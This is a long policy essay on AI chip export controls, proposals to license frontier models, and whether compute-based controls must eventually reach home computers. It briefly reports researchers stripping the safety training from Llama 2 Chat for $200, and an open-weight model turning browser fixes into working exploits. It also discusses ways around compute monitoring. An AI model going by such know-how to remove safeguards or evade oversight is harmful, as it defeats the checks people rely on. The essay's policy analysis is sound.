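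So the category depends on how the maker designs and sells the chip, and buyers can ignore it. Akin Gump points out that the April 2024 changes still did not explain what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" means. BIS did relax its licensing policy for chips outside the data-centre category, which it called "less sensitive". Officials now judge those applications on their merits without presuming refusal.

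According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*, a computer containing a chip that requires a notice also requires one. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 was therefore in much the same position as the Power Mac G4 in 1999, sold freely in the United States but subject to a notice for export to China.

### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

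The next change concerned high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component used in almost every advanced data-centre AI chip. AI processors need a great deal of data and can work only as fast as their memory supplies it. HBM speeds up that supply by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack right next to the processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as item 3A090.c. BIS wanted to slow Chinese companies that were designing their own AI chips but relied on imported HBM. It had been restricting sales of chip-making machines to China since 2022.

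The test again uses a density, and the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres must be more than 2. The H100 gets about 3,350 gigabytes a second from five stacks, or 670 from each. A stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 6. The RTX 4090 uses ordinary graphics memory, in twelve chips that each supply 84 gigabytes a second from a package of about 170 square millimetres, so their density is about 0.5, a quarter of the limit.

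BIS chose the limit to separate HBM from consumer memory, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. It divided bandwidth by area because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let buyers get around it by using more stacks of a smaller size.

Exporters have had to comply since 31 December 2024. Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo need a licence, with refusal presumed for companies headquartered there and approval presumed for others. The control applies to HBM only as a separate part. Once a manufacturer has built it into a chip or device, the rules for that product apply instead, so a consumer device does not need a licence merely because it contains HBM. US and allied companies can also send less dense stacks to packaging plants that they or other allied firms run in China, provided they keep track of the stacks.

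The same rule clarified that exporting a software key can require the same permission as exporting the controlled hardware it unlocks. BIS was thinking mainly of chip-design software, but this would also matter for AI chips that run only with a valid key.

### Is this the last step of the slide?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling AI chips, which China had to import, in October 2022, when no US rule limited who could train or release a model. It first put export controls on some models' weights in January 2025. This order differs from the slide argument, in which governments turn to hardware after their rules on models fail.

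The widening of the controls supports the critics to some extent. BIS set a threshold, Nvidia designed products to fit below it, and a year later BIS extended the rule to cover them, along with a card that people buy to play games. Someone who had predicted this in 2022 would have been right, and sooner than most sceptics would have expected. The chip controls also show that an agency can redesign its test when the old one stops working, as BIS did by adding a measure of performance density.

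But BIS lowered the limit only for data-centre chips, from 4,800 to as little as 1,600. The limit for gaming cards stayed at 4,800, and the RTX 4090 came under control because BIS dropped the link test. The notices and licences also apply only to exports to certain countries, so a buyer in Germany or Japan could get an RTX 4090 as freely as one in the United States.

The slide argument is about hardware that can run a model. That depends mainly on memory, which item 3A090 does not limit. The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090 D both have 24 gigabytes, so someone in Shanghai with the D version can run every model that fits on the original, roughly a tenth more slowly. The rule would do almost nothing to stop people running AI models at home, but it fits the purpose that BIS gave, which was to limit large-scale training and military computing in China.

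The critics' best evidence about the future is that the 4,800 threshold is fixed. BIS wrote the gaming exemption to stop the control from spreading to more chips outside data centres, and kept it in December 2024, but a fixed threshold covers more of those chips as cards get faster. The RTX 4080, the second-best gaming card of its generation at launch, has a TPP of about 3,100. Its successor of early 2025, the RTX 5080, has about 3,600. Two more generations with the same percentage gain would reach 4,800. In the 1990s officials raised the limit when ordinary computers caught up with it. If BIS left its threshold in place, the second-best gaming cards would start to need notices for China without a new decision.

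## 2023: proposals to license frontier models, and the argument that licensing must reach the hardware

In the spring of 2023, while the Bureau of Industry and Security was limiting the chips that China could buy, Americans began to argue about whether developers at home should need the government's permission to train or release a powerful model. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. By July researchers had published a detailed plan for such licences, and a critic had replied that licensing could work only if governments watched every computer.

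### The proposals

The most drastic proposal was to halt large training runs rather than license them. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, called in a TIME essay for an indefinite worldwide halt, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down their large GPU clusters and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. They would also track all GPUs sold, which taken literally includes every gaming card, and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

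Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for much less when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted Congress to set up a regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. An agency would have had trouble applying that test to a planned model, because nobody could reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

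*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out a plan for regulating frontier models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every part. Governments would set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and check that they complied. Licensing was the strictest option. A company would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. It might need another to develop the model, since thieves could steal a model before release and companies use unreleased models internally. The authors cited US rules on experimental aircraft and on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens as precedents. They thought that only the riskiest AI work justified licensing, and that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion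 to the danger.

They considered requiring a licence for any planned model above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. A developer knows its compute budget in advance, and one that can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. But the same compute produces a more capable model every year as algorithms improve, so they suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests. They also considered covering only models likely to surpass the best model that testers had already found safe. That threshold would rise whenever testers found a stronger model safe.

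The choice between these rules matters a great deal for the slide argument, because a falling compute threshold would bring more developers under licensing each year without a new vote, while the other rule would release more of them. Anderljung and colleagues recommended neither. They did foresee "regulatory creep", a danger critics also describe, in which officials who keep a list of dangerous capabilities may define them more and more broadly. To guard against this, they suggested that legislatures write the criteria into law.

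### The critics' case

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had seen a draft of the plan and made the fullest case that licensing must reach the hardware. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argues that nobody can guarantee such a model will be used harmlessly, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead. But a company that holds the full model can do far more with it than its customers can. If AI becomes very powerful, Howard expects everyone who wants to compete to look for a way round the restriction, either by stealing a model or by training their own.

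Licensing would have to stop unlicensed developers from training frontier models, and Howard thinks it cannot. Hundreds of companies could afford a frontier run. Owners of gaming cards could also install a small program and train a model together over the internet, much as volunteers lent their computers to the protein-research project Folding@home. Monitoring would therefore have to be built into the chips, and every chipmaker would have to include it, or people who wanted to avoid it would buy from one that did not. Howard concludes that licensing could deliver the safety it promises only through the bombing of data centres and "global surveillance of all computers".

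In 2023 the argument's claim about gaming cards was a forecast. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues still said it was technically infeasible to spread training across huge numbers of home machines, though they knew of no basic reason it would stay that way. Howard also limits his argument to a future in which AI becomes enormously powerful. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and somewhat harmful to competition, but tolerable.

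He would rather make people liable for harmful uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself. He writes that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but a much smaller job than restricting all the world's computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar view from the falling cost of training in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so officials would have to find unlicensed training by monitoring data centres. As better chips and algorithms bring costs down, smaller and smaller customers could train an equally capable model. Catching them would take "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and an unprecedented degree of international cooperation,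 and eventually there would be too many developers to police. Narayanan and Kapoor were predicting that licensing would fail, not that it would spread.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the surveillance needed to stop unlicensed training of frontier systems "Orwellian." He also doubted that other countries, China in particular, would follow the same rules, according to R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, an extract from TIME.

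### Shavit's concession

Howard also quoted Yonadav Shavit, an advocate of monitoring who was then at Harvard and co-wrote the licensing plan with 23 others. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way for governments to check that nobody is breaking rules on large training runs. Data-centre chips would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in their memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the copies with the developer's records of its training runs, and a directory would list the owner of every chip.

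He left home computers out of the design and acknowledged the gap this created. If someone trained a model illegally, others could copy it without detection and run it on consumer GPUs. Stopping them through the hardware "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Howard cites this sentence as if it were about training, but Shavit was writing about the misuse of finished models. The concession is still important because an advocate of monitoring accepted that chip rules could not control a model once it had spread.

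An appendix to the same paper gives the critics more support. In it, Shavit says that if a given ability comes to need fewer chips, governments could gradually enforce their rules on smaller quantities of specialised hardware. Although he thought it unacceptable to police home computers, he also considers what to do if criminals learned to do large-scale training on consumer chips. He suggests looking for hidden data centres, regulating the fast switches that link chips together, or possibly retrofitting consumer chips so that inspectors could monitor them too. He offers these as possibilities and does not recommend them.

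His mathematics shows how the work of inspection would grow. If each chip in an illegal run has kept a copy, the number of chips to inspect is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − b)

where p is the chance of catching the run that inspectors want and b is the share of all monitored chips that took part in it. For a 90% chance of catching a run that used a fifth of the chips, inspectors need to check only 11. If the run used one chip in a thousand, they need about 2,300. Suppose that a country had 100 million gaming cards and that 10,000 of their owners joined in an illegal run. Inspectors would then have to check about 23,000 cards, which is a lot of visits to people's homes but a small fraction of the total. The greater intrusion would be on everyone else. All 100 million cards would need the recording software and a registered owner, or the sample would miss the ones that mattered.

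### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the critics' reasoning runs as follows.

1. Some AI models are so dangerous that nobody should train or release one without a licence.
2. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, however little compute went into it.
3. Every year developers need less compute to reach the same ability.
4. Dangerous models will therefore slip below any fixed threshold, and the government must lower it until it covers nearly every model.
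5. By then too many people will be able to train such models for officials to find them all, and anyone can copy a finished one.
6. The only thing left that officials can find and withhold is the hardware, which by then includes home computers.
7. The government must therefore control home computers or let the licence fail.
8. Governments will not let the licence fail.

Without its last step, the argument offers a choice between two bad outcomes rather than a prediction. That step has the least support. Howard comes closest to supporting it when he warns that a government that starts down this path may find it impossible to turn back.

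Advocates of licensing also dispute that a model stays equally dangerous for ever. Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model adds significantly to what people could do without it, and they expect some risks to shrink as defences improve. A model that needs a licence this year might not need one in five years, even with the same abilities. This is a good reply for some dangers. If defenders have used a strong model to find and repair the flaws in common software, a weaker model that can find the same flaws does little harm. But the reply is weak for a model that can help a beginner make a pathogen, unless someone has also built the defence. Once a million people have such a model, one more copy adds little risk, but the total risk is much higher than before.

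The plan also rejects the idea that governments must keep lowering the threshold at any cost. If millions of people could train frontier models, it suggests, governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to defend against harmful uses, accepting that licensing would fail for small models. Officials would not have to follow this advice.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

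People who make the slide argument often run together three claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others.

Some argue that licensing frontier models is useless without controlling hardware. Advocates of licensing agree about the chips in large data centres, which they would monitor to enforce the licence. Whether controls must also cover home computers depends on the licence's purpose. A licence meant to keep an ability out of everyone's hands permanently would need to cover any machine that could train or run the model. A licence meant to delay the spread of new abilities, and to let someone test them first, can work for a while without controls on gaming cards.

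Alec Muffett predicted that governments would extend licensing from models to hardware, and Doctorow made a similar prediction about computers in general. Only the behaviour of governments can test this, and the record so far is mixed. Officials dropped controls on small computers in the 1990s but brought a gaming card under export control in 2023.

The remaining claim, which Howard, Thierer and Shavit all accept, is that extending control to home computers would be wrong. Yudkowsky's essay rejects it, though he agrees with Howard that strict control of AI would have to include tracking ordinary GPUs or something like it. Yudkowsky concludes that governments should do this, while Howard concludes that they should not start.

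The moral claim also makes the prediction somewhat less likely to come true. A legislature will find it hard to pass a rule on home computers if nearly everyone, including the researchers who design monitoring schemes, finds it unacceptable. The critics' best answer is that nobody will propose such a rule in one step. A falling threshold, a register of data-centre chips and then a register of faster gaming cards might each seem modest at the time.

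### The reply: only industrial-scale computing need be covered

Advocates of compute rules answer that governments need to monitor only the hardware that can train a frontier model, which is a tiny part of the world's stock. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough of them for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. A university laboratory, a start-up or a person at home would not have come near that threshold.

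In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposes allowing only authorised computing providers to acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed companies to use the computing power needed for the most capable models. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply technology that chip factories cannot do without, so they could insist that makers sell these chips only to countries that keep track of them and know who is using them. Scharre's precedent is nuclear power. Governments control weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and 32 countries run nuclear power stations while only nine have nuclear weapons.

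A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes a similar scheme. A registry would record the owner of each advanced AI chip, and anyone with a large number of them would have to register a training run before starting it. The scheme would exclude gaming chips because they have slower connections. The article responds to the objection about joint training over the internet by arguing that an effort large enough to matter would involve so many people, or so much money, that intelligence agencies could probably detect it.

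These schemes included both kinds of control from the beginning, so they are not examples of controls spreading from models to hardware. Someone who objects to any licence on chips can fairly criticise them, but someone who worries about home computers has to show that the line between industrial and home computing will not hold.

Sastry and colleagues concede that people might one day train models by linking many gaming GPUs, and that a determined group might accept the loss of speed. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. A rule on industrial-scale computing would not have stopped them. For such cases, the paper recommends tools other than compute controls.

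Their safeguards are meant to stop a rule from spreading. Regulators would review every threshold at least once a year to check whether it had become too strict or too loose. The law would limit what kinds of control an agency could impose, what information it could demand and whom it could cover. Legal limits can stop an agency, as when an appeals court struck down the broadcast-flag rule because Congress had not given the FCC power over devices. A later Congress could remove the limits.

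Because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, Scharre would prefer researchers to use powerful models through a national computing service. That protects the public only while nobody leaks or steals the weights. After a leak or theft, people could run the model on hardware that his scheme does not cover, and the government would face the problem that Shavit thought it could not solve acceptably.

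### What a few years are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a licence with a compute threshold might "buy a few years of time", but they mean this as a criticism. Sastry and colleagues expect much the same delay and think it worth having. They predict that people will become able to do many risky things with AI on hardware outside any control, so society will have to use the more powerful, controllable machines early enough to build defences. On this view, a licence only has to keep the newest abilities in a few hands until others have prepared for them.

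How useful a head start is for defenders depends on the danger. A year would be very valuable against software flaws, which programmers can sometimes repair within days, but less so against new biological weapons, which take much longer to prepare for. It also depends on whether anyone uses the time to build defences, since licensing alone won't produce them.

The years of delay that give defenders time would also leave licensed companies with a technology that everyone else lacked, and Howard worries about this gap in power. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan could concentrate power, lead to abuse by governments, and let companies influence their regulator. They suggest rules against abuse of market power and public support for wide access to low-risk AI, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

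### Calls for and against licences since 2025

By May 2025 Altman, the best-known executive to ask for licences in 2023, was no longer making the case for them. Testifying to the Senate again, he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the industry's lobbying for licences as a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies turn their regulator to their own advantage.

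The idea came back in 2026. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A power to block releases can work without making companies apply for a licence, but it gives officials the same final say.

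In October 2026, the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* went further, asking Congress to set up public licensing, independent safety tests and liability rules for frontier AI before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It argued that the law normally relies on insurance and compensation after an accident, which cannot work for a catastrophe, so permission has to come first. Sastry and colleagues had defended advance controls on the same ground. The article pointed out that the United States still had no such licence, only a voluntary commitment that six AI and chip companies had signed at the White House on 29 September.

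These calls show that interest in licensing can collapse and revive within three years. Neither includes controls on home computers, so they are little evidence of whether licensing would spread to all AI chips.

### What would count as evidence

The prediction that governments will extend a licence can be tested if people agree beforehand on what would confirm it. A control can widen in five ways.

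| What changes | Evidence for the slide argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A government lowers the compute or chip speed at which a rule begins | It raises the figure, or drops the rule |
| Items | Rules on data-centre chips extend to gaming cards or laptops | Exemptions for consumer products survive several revisions |
| People | Duties on a few large developers extend to small firms, universities or individuals | The duties stay with the largest companies |
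| Duties | Reporting turns into registration, or registration into a licence that officials can refuse | The duties expire or become voluntary |
| Reach | A rule on exports becomes a rule on what people own or run at home | The rule continues to apply only to foreign buyers and users |

The chip rules of October 2023 are already evidence that controls spread to lower thresholds, more items and more people. They did not extend the reach of controls, which matters most because the slippery-slope argument ends with rules on home computers.

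A fixed threshold can come to cover more products or developers over time, as the limit on gaming cards may do, while a low threshold may have been low from the start. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. The order set both thresholds at once, so the lower one isn't evidence that controls gradually expanded, but it does show that officials will go far below the frontier for a danger that worries them enough.

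A new control on gaming cards would be strong evidence that controls on frontier models spread to other chips if officials justified it by pointing to models that people train or run at home. It would be much weaker evidence if they were trying to slow a rival country's armed forces. Bills are weaker evidence than laws because Congress often doesn't pass the broadest ones, such as the copy-protection bill of 2002.

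## Why a fixed training threshold weakens each year

Critics who argue for controls on all hardware start from the claim that developers need less compute every year to build a model of a given ability. Nearly everyone who has measured this agrees, but their estimates of the yearly reduction range from under twofold to sixtyfold. The faster the actual reduction, the sooner a fixed threshold stops covering the kind of model it was meant to cover.

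### Better algorithms and better data

The training compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a developer can match this year's model with a third of the compute next year and a ninth the year after.

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at threefold, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from the falling price of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists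 both alongside a fourfold guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement between the two threefold estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second is based on the cost of running models, not training them.

Estimates that use newer models and include the later stages of training are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Among the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, it found that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. It forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year,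 with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year if the training data and the size of the model stay the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count better data, which Epoch AI suspects is the source of most of the improvement. The estimates that include data are the relevant ones for a regulator, because a model is just as capable whether it improved through better data or new algorithms.

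Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, which counts against the critics' argument. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, someone with a few gaming cards benefits less than the headline rate suggests. The experiment's runs were tiny, however, so the result may not hold at the sizes that matter.

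The effect is visible in individual models, without fitting a curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
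| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Yes |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Grok 4 six months later with about an 86th of the compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so this comparison exaggerates Kimi K2.5's efficiency. Kimi K2.5 used about an 11th of the compute of GPT-5. All three open-weight models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover GPT-4 but none of them.

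### Cheaper chips

Hardware improves more slowly and more predictably. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, or double the performance every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Together, the two trends quickly lower the cost of training a model of a given ability. Sastry and colleagues put the minimum cost of 10^26 operations at $100 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the price of renting chips falls in line with the price of buying them, the cost of training a model of the same ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, to around $250,000 after four years. A university department or a small company could pay that.

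### 10^26 operations on gaming cards

Critics are concerned about home computers, so this estimate uses gaming cards. If a card sustains 10^14 operations a second, about 30% of the RTX 4090's top speed, it does about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would take that card about 32,000 years, or 32,000 such cards one year if they worked together perfectly.

Now suppose that the ability stays the same while algorithms improve. The card-years needed after four years depend almost entirely on the assumed rate.

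| Assumed progress per year | Fall in compute after four years | Card-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.6-fold | 4,800 |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 390 |
| 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 3 |
| 20-fold | 160,000-fold | 0.2 |

If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run that would have filled a large data centre eventually needs only 390 cards running for a year. They would draw about 175 kilowatts, more than a house can supply but too little to make a warehouse conspicuous.

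The last two rows are doubtful because they assume that progress continues at the highest measured rates for four years. Epoch AI points out that such rates look odd in hindsight. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model's training about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Even the threefold row is an ideal that no group of home computers could reach, because of their limited memory and slow connections.

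### Memory and slow links

Training takes more memory than running a model because, for each weight, the program usually also stores a correction, called a gradient, and two running averages that guide the next step. Even at two bytes for each of these four numbers, a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most 3 billion weights on its own. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so it would take 224 cards just to store these numbers.

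Those cards must also exchange data with one another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. H100s in a data centre do this 120,000 times as fast. In the simplest method, every machine keeps a copy of the model and shares its gradients after each step. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, sharing them once over a home connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

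Engineers have found ways to send much less data between machines. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing anything, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also round the gradients to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest. Pluralis Research splits the model between machines so that none needs enough memory to hold all of it, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights over a network of volunteers.

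The savings require extra compute, and the amount grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as many operations as a single data centre for the same result. Under that rule, a group in the example that wanted to finish in one year would need roughly 400,000 cards at the start, and about 1,700 after four years of threefold annual progress. Nobody has tested the rule at that scale, and the model would still have to fit in the cards' memory.

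*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two developments that people often confuse. Large companies are learning to spread one training run over several of their own data centres, which are as easy to find as before. Volunteers and start-ups are pooling scattered machines over the ordinary internet. This second kind of training could escape a threshold enforced through data centres.

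In December 2025 the largest scattered training runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, so on those trends they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because few people would contribute enough hardware. At its peak the protein project Folding@home did 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, equal to about 24,000 of the example's cards. A hundred days at that speed would total about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. A network like Bitcoin's, with some $30 billion of equipment, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations, but people run Bitcoin machines to earn money.

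Howard's scenario of home users training a frontier model together is still unlikely this decade. But Howard's argument doesn't require them to reach the frontier. A network that could train the equivalent of a three-year-old frontier model would defeat a threshold meant to keep that model's abilities out of circulation.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can save compute by training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance for 3% of its training compute. DeepSeek later trained several smaller Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports these models' scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The memory column assumes four bits per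 weight.

| Model | Weights | Memory to run it | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter version fits on one gaming card and kept most of R1's score. The smallest version lost more than half of R1's score on AIME, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces compute several-fold across many kinds of task, but probably not tenfold. Developers who want only one narrow ability can reduce it much more, which matters if that ability is dangerous.

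About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output are enough for this, whereas DeepSeek-V3's own pretraining used 14.8 trillion. A law that counts only the operations in the student's training would miss nearly all the compute behind its abilities. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would fix that in principle, but a regulator would have to find out where the training text came from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models, which suggests how hard that could be.

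Licensing still has some effect, because a company that keeps its best model private, or sells it only to selected customers, gives rivals little to copy. Measured rates of algorithmic progress already include some distillation, so multiplying the two savings would overstate the total.

### More computing at run time

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and a user can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both improve results without further training, but use more operations per question. Teaching a model to reason does take some extra training, though often little. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning improved results on some tests as much as the Transformer had, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

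*Beyond Training* (2026) treats heavy computing at run time as a loophole in training thresholds, separate from better algorithms. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's power include run-time computing. Such a measure would be hard to write into a licence, because customers decide after the model's release how long it runs on each task. *Beyond Training* notes that a threshold on run-time computing would also go out of date, because efficiency improves there too.

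This loophole helps large operators more than home users. Making a hundred attempts at each problem takes a hundred times the computing, so a single card takes a hundred times as long. Barnett (2026) argues similarly in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of run-time computing, only large clusters could supply it, and a government that monitors training would already be watching those clusters.

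### Running a published model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without training it themselves. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Developers of small models tend to tune them for well-known tests, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best model that would run on a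 MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on an index of general ability in the two years to May 2026.

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, and were about four months behind it on Epoch AI's index between January and May 2026. Many are too big for a home computer. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. People who want to run it will mostly rent servers, and a government could still require the servers' owners to identify their customers.

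The lag matters most for dangerous skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of 6 to 7 months. It also lists a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each.

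A developer that publishes such a model can no longer monitor its users, ban them or withdraw it, as AISI points out.

A control on running such a model would therefore reach home computers much sooner than a control on training one. By the estimates above, a single gaming card can run a model with last year's frontier abilities, but training one would take thousands of gaming cards. A government that only wants to stop dangerous training has years before it needs to consider gaming cards, but one that wants to stop people from using a dangerous model that is already public has perhaps a year. After that, the critics are right about what enforcement would take.

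Barnett accepts this. Containing such a model would mean monitoring even the small clusters that could run it, which "may prove prohibitively difficult", so Barnett argues for strict controls on frontier training to prevent it from being built.

### Keep the number or lower it

If these trends continue and a regulator keeps its threshold at 10^26 operations, developers will be able to build, without a licence, models with the abilities that first worried it. To keep covering those abilities at threefold progress a year, the regulator would have to cut the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. That would cover every model in the first table, and anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars to spend on training would need a licence.

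Barnett distinguishes two problems. A developer in a monitored data centre might train a dangerous model with less compute than the legal threshold, which the government could address by lowering the threshold. The training run might also shrink until it fits on machines that nobody monitors, and then the government must also track smaller clusters. The paper lists other responses, such as limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic of a scattered training run, and assigning intelligence agencies to the search. According to the paper, tracking smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive, and the whole approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

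It also recommends restricting research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise no threshold could last more than a few months. The slide argument doesn't cover this kind of widening. A government could leave gaming cards alone but control publications and researchers, which many people would find just as objectionable.

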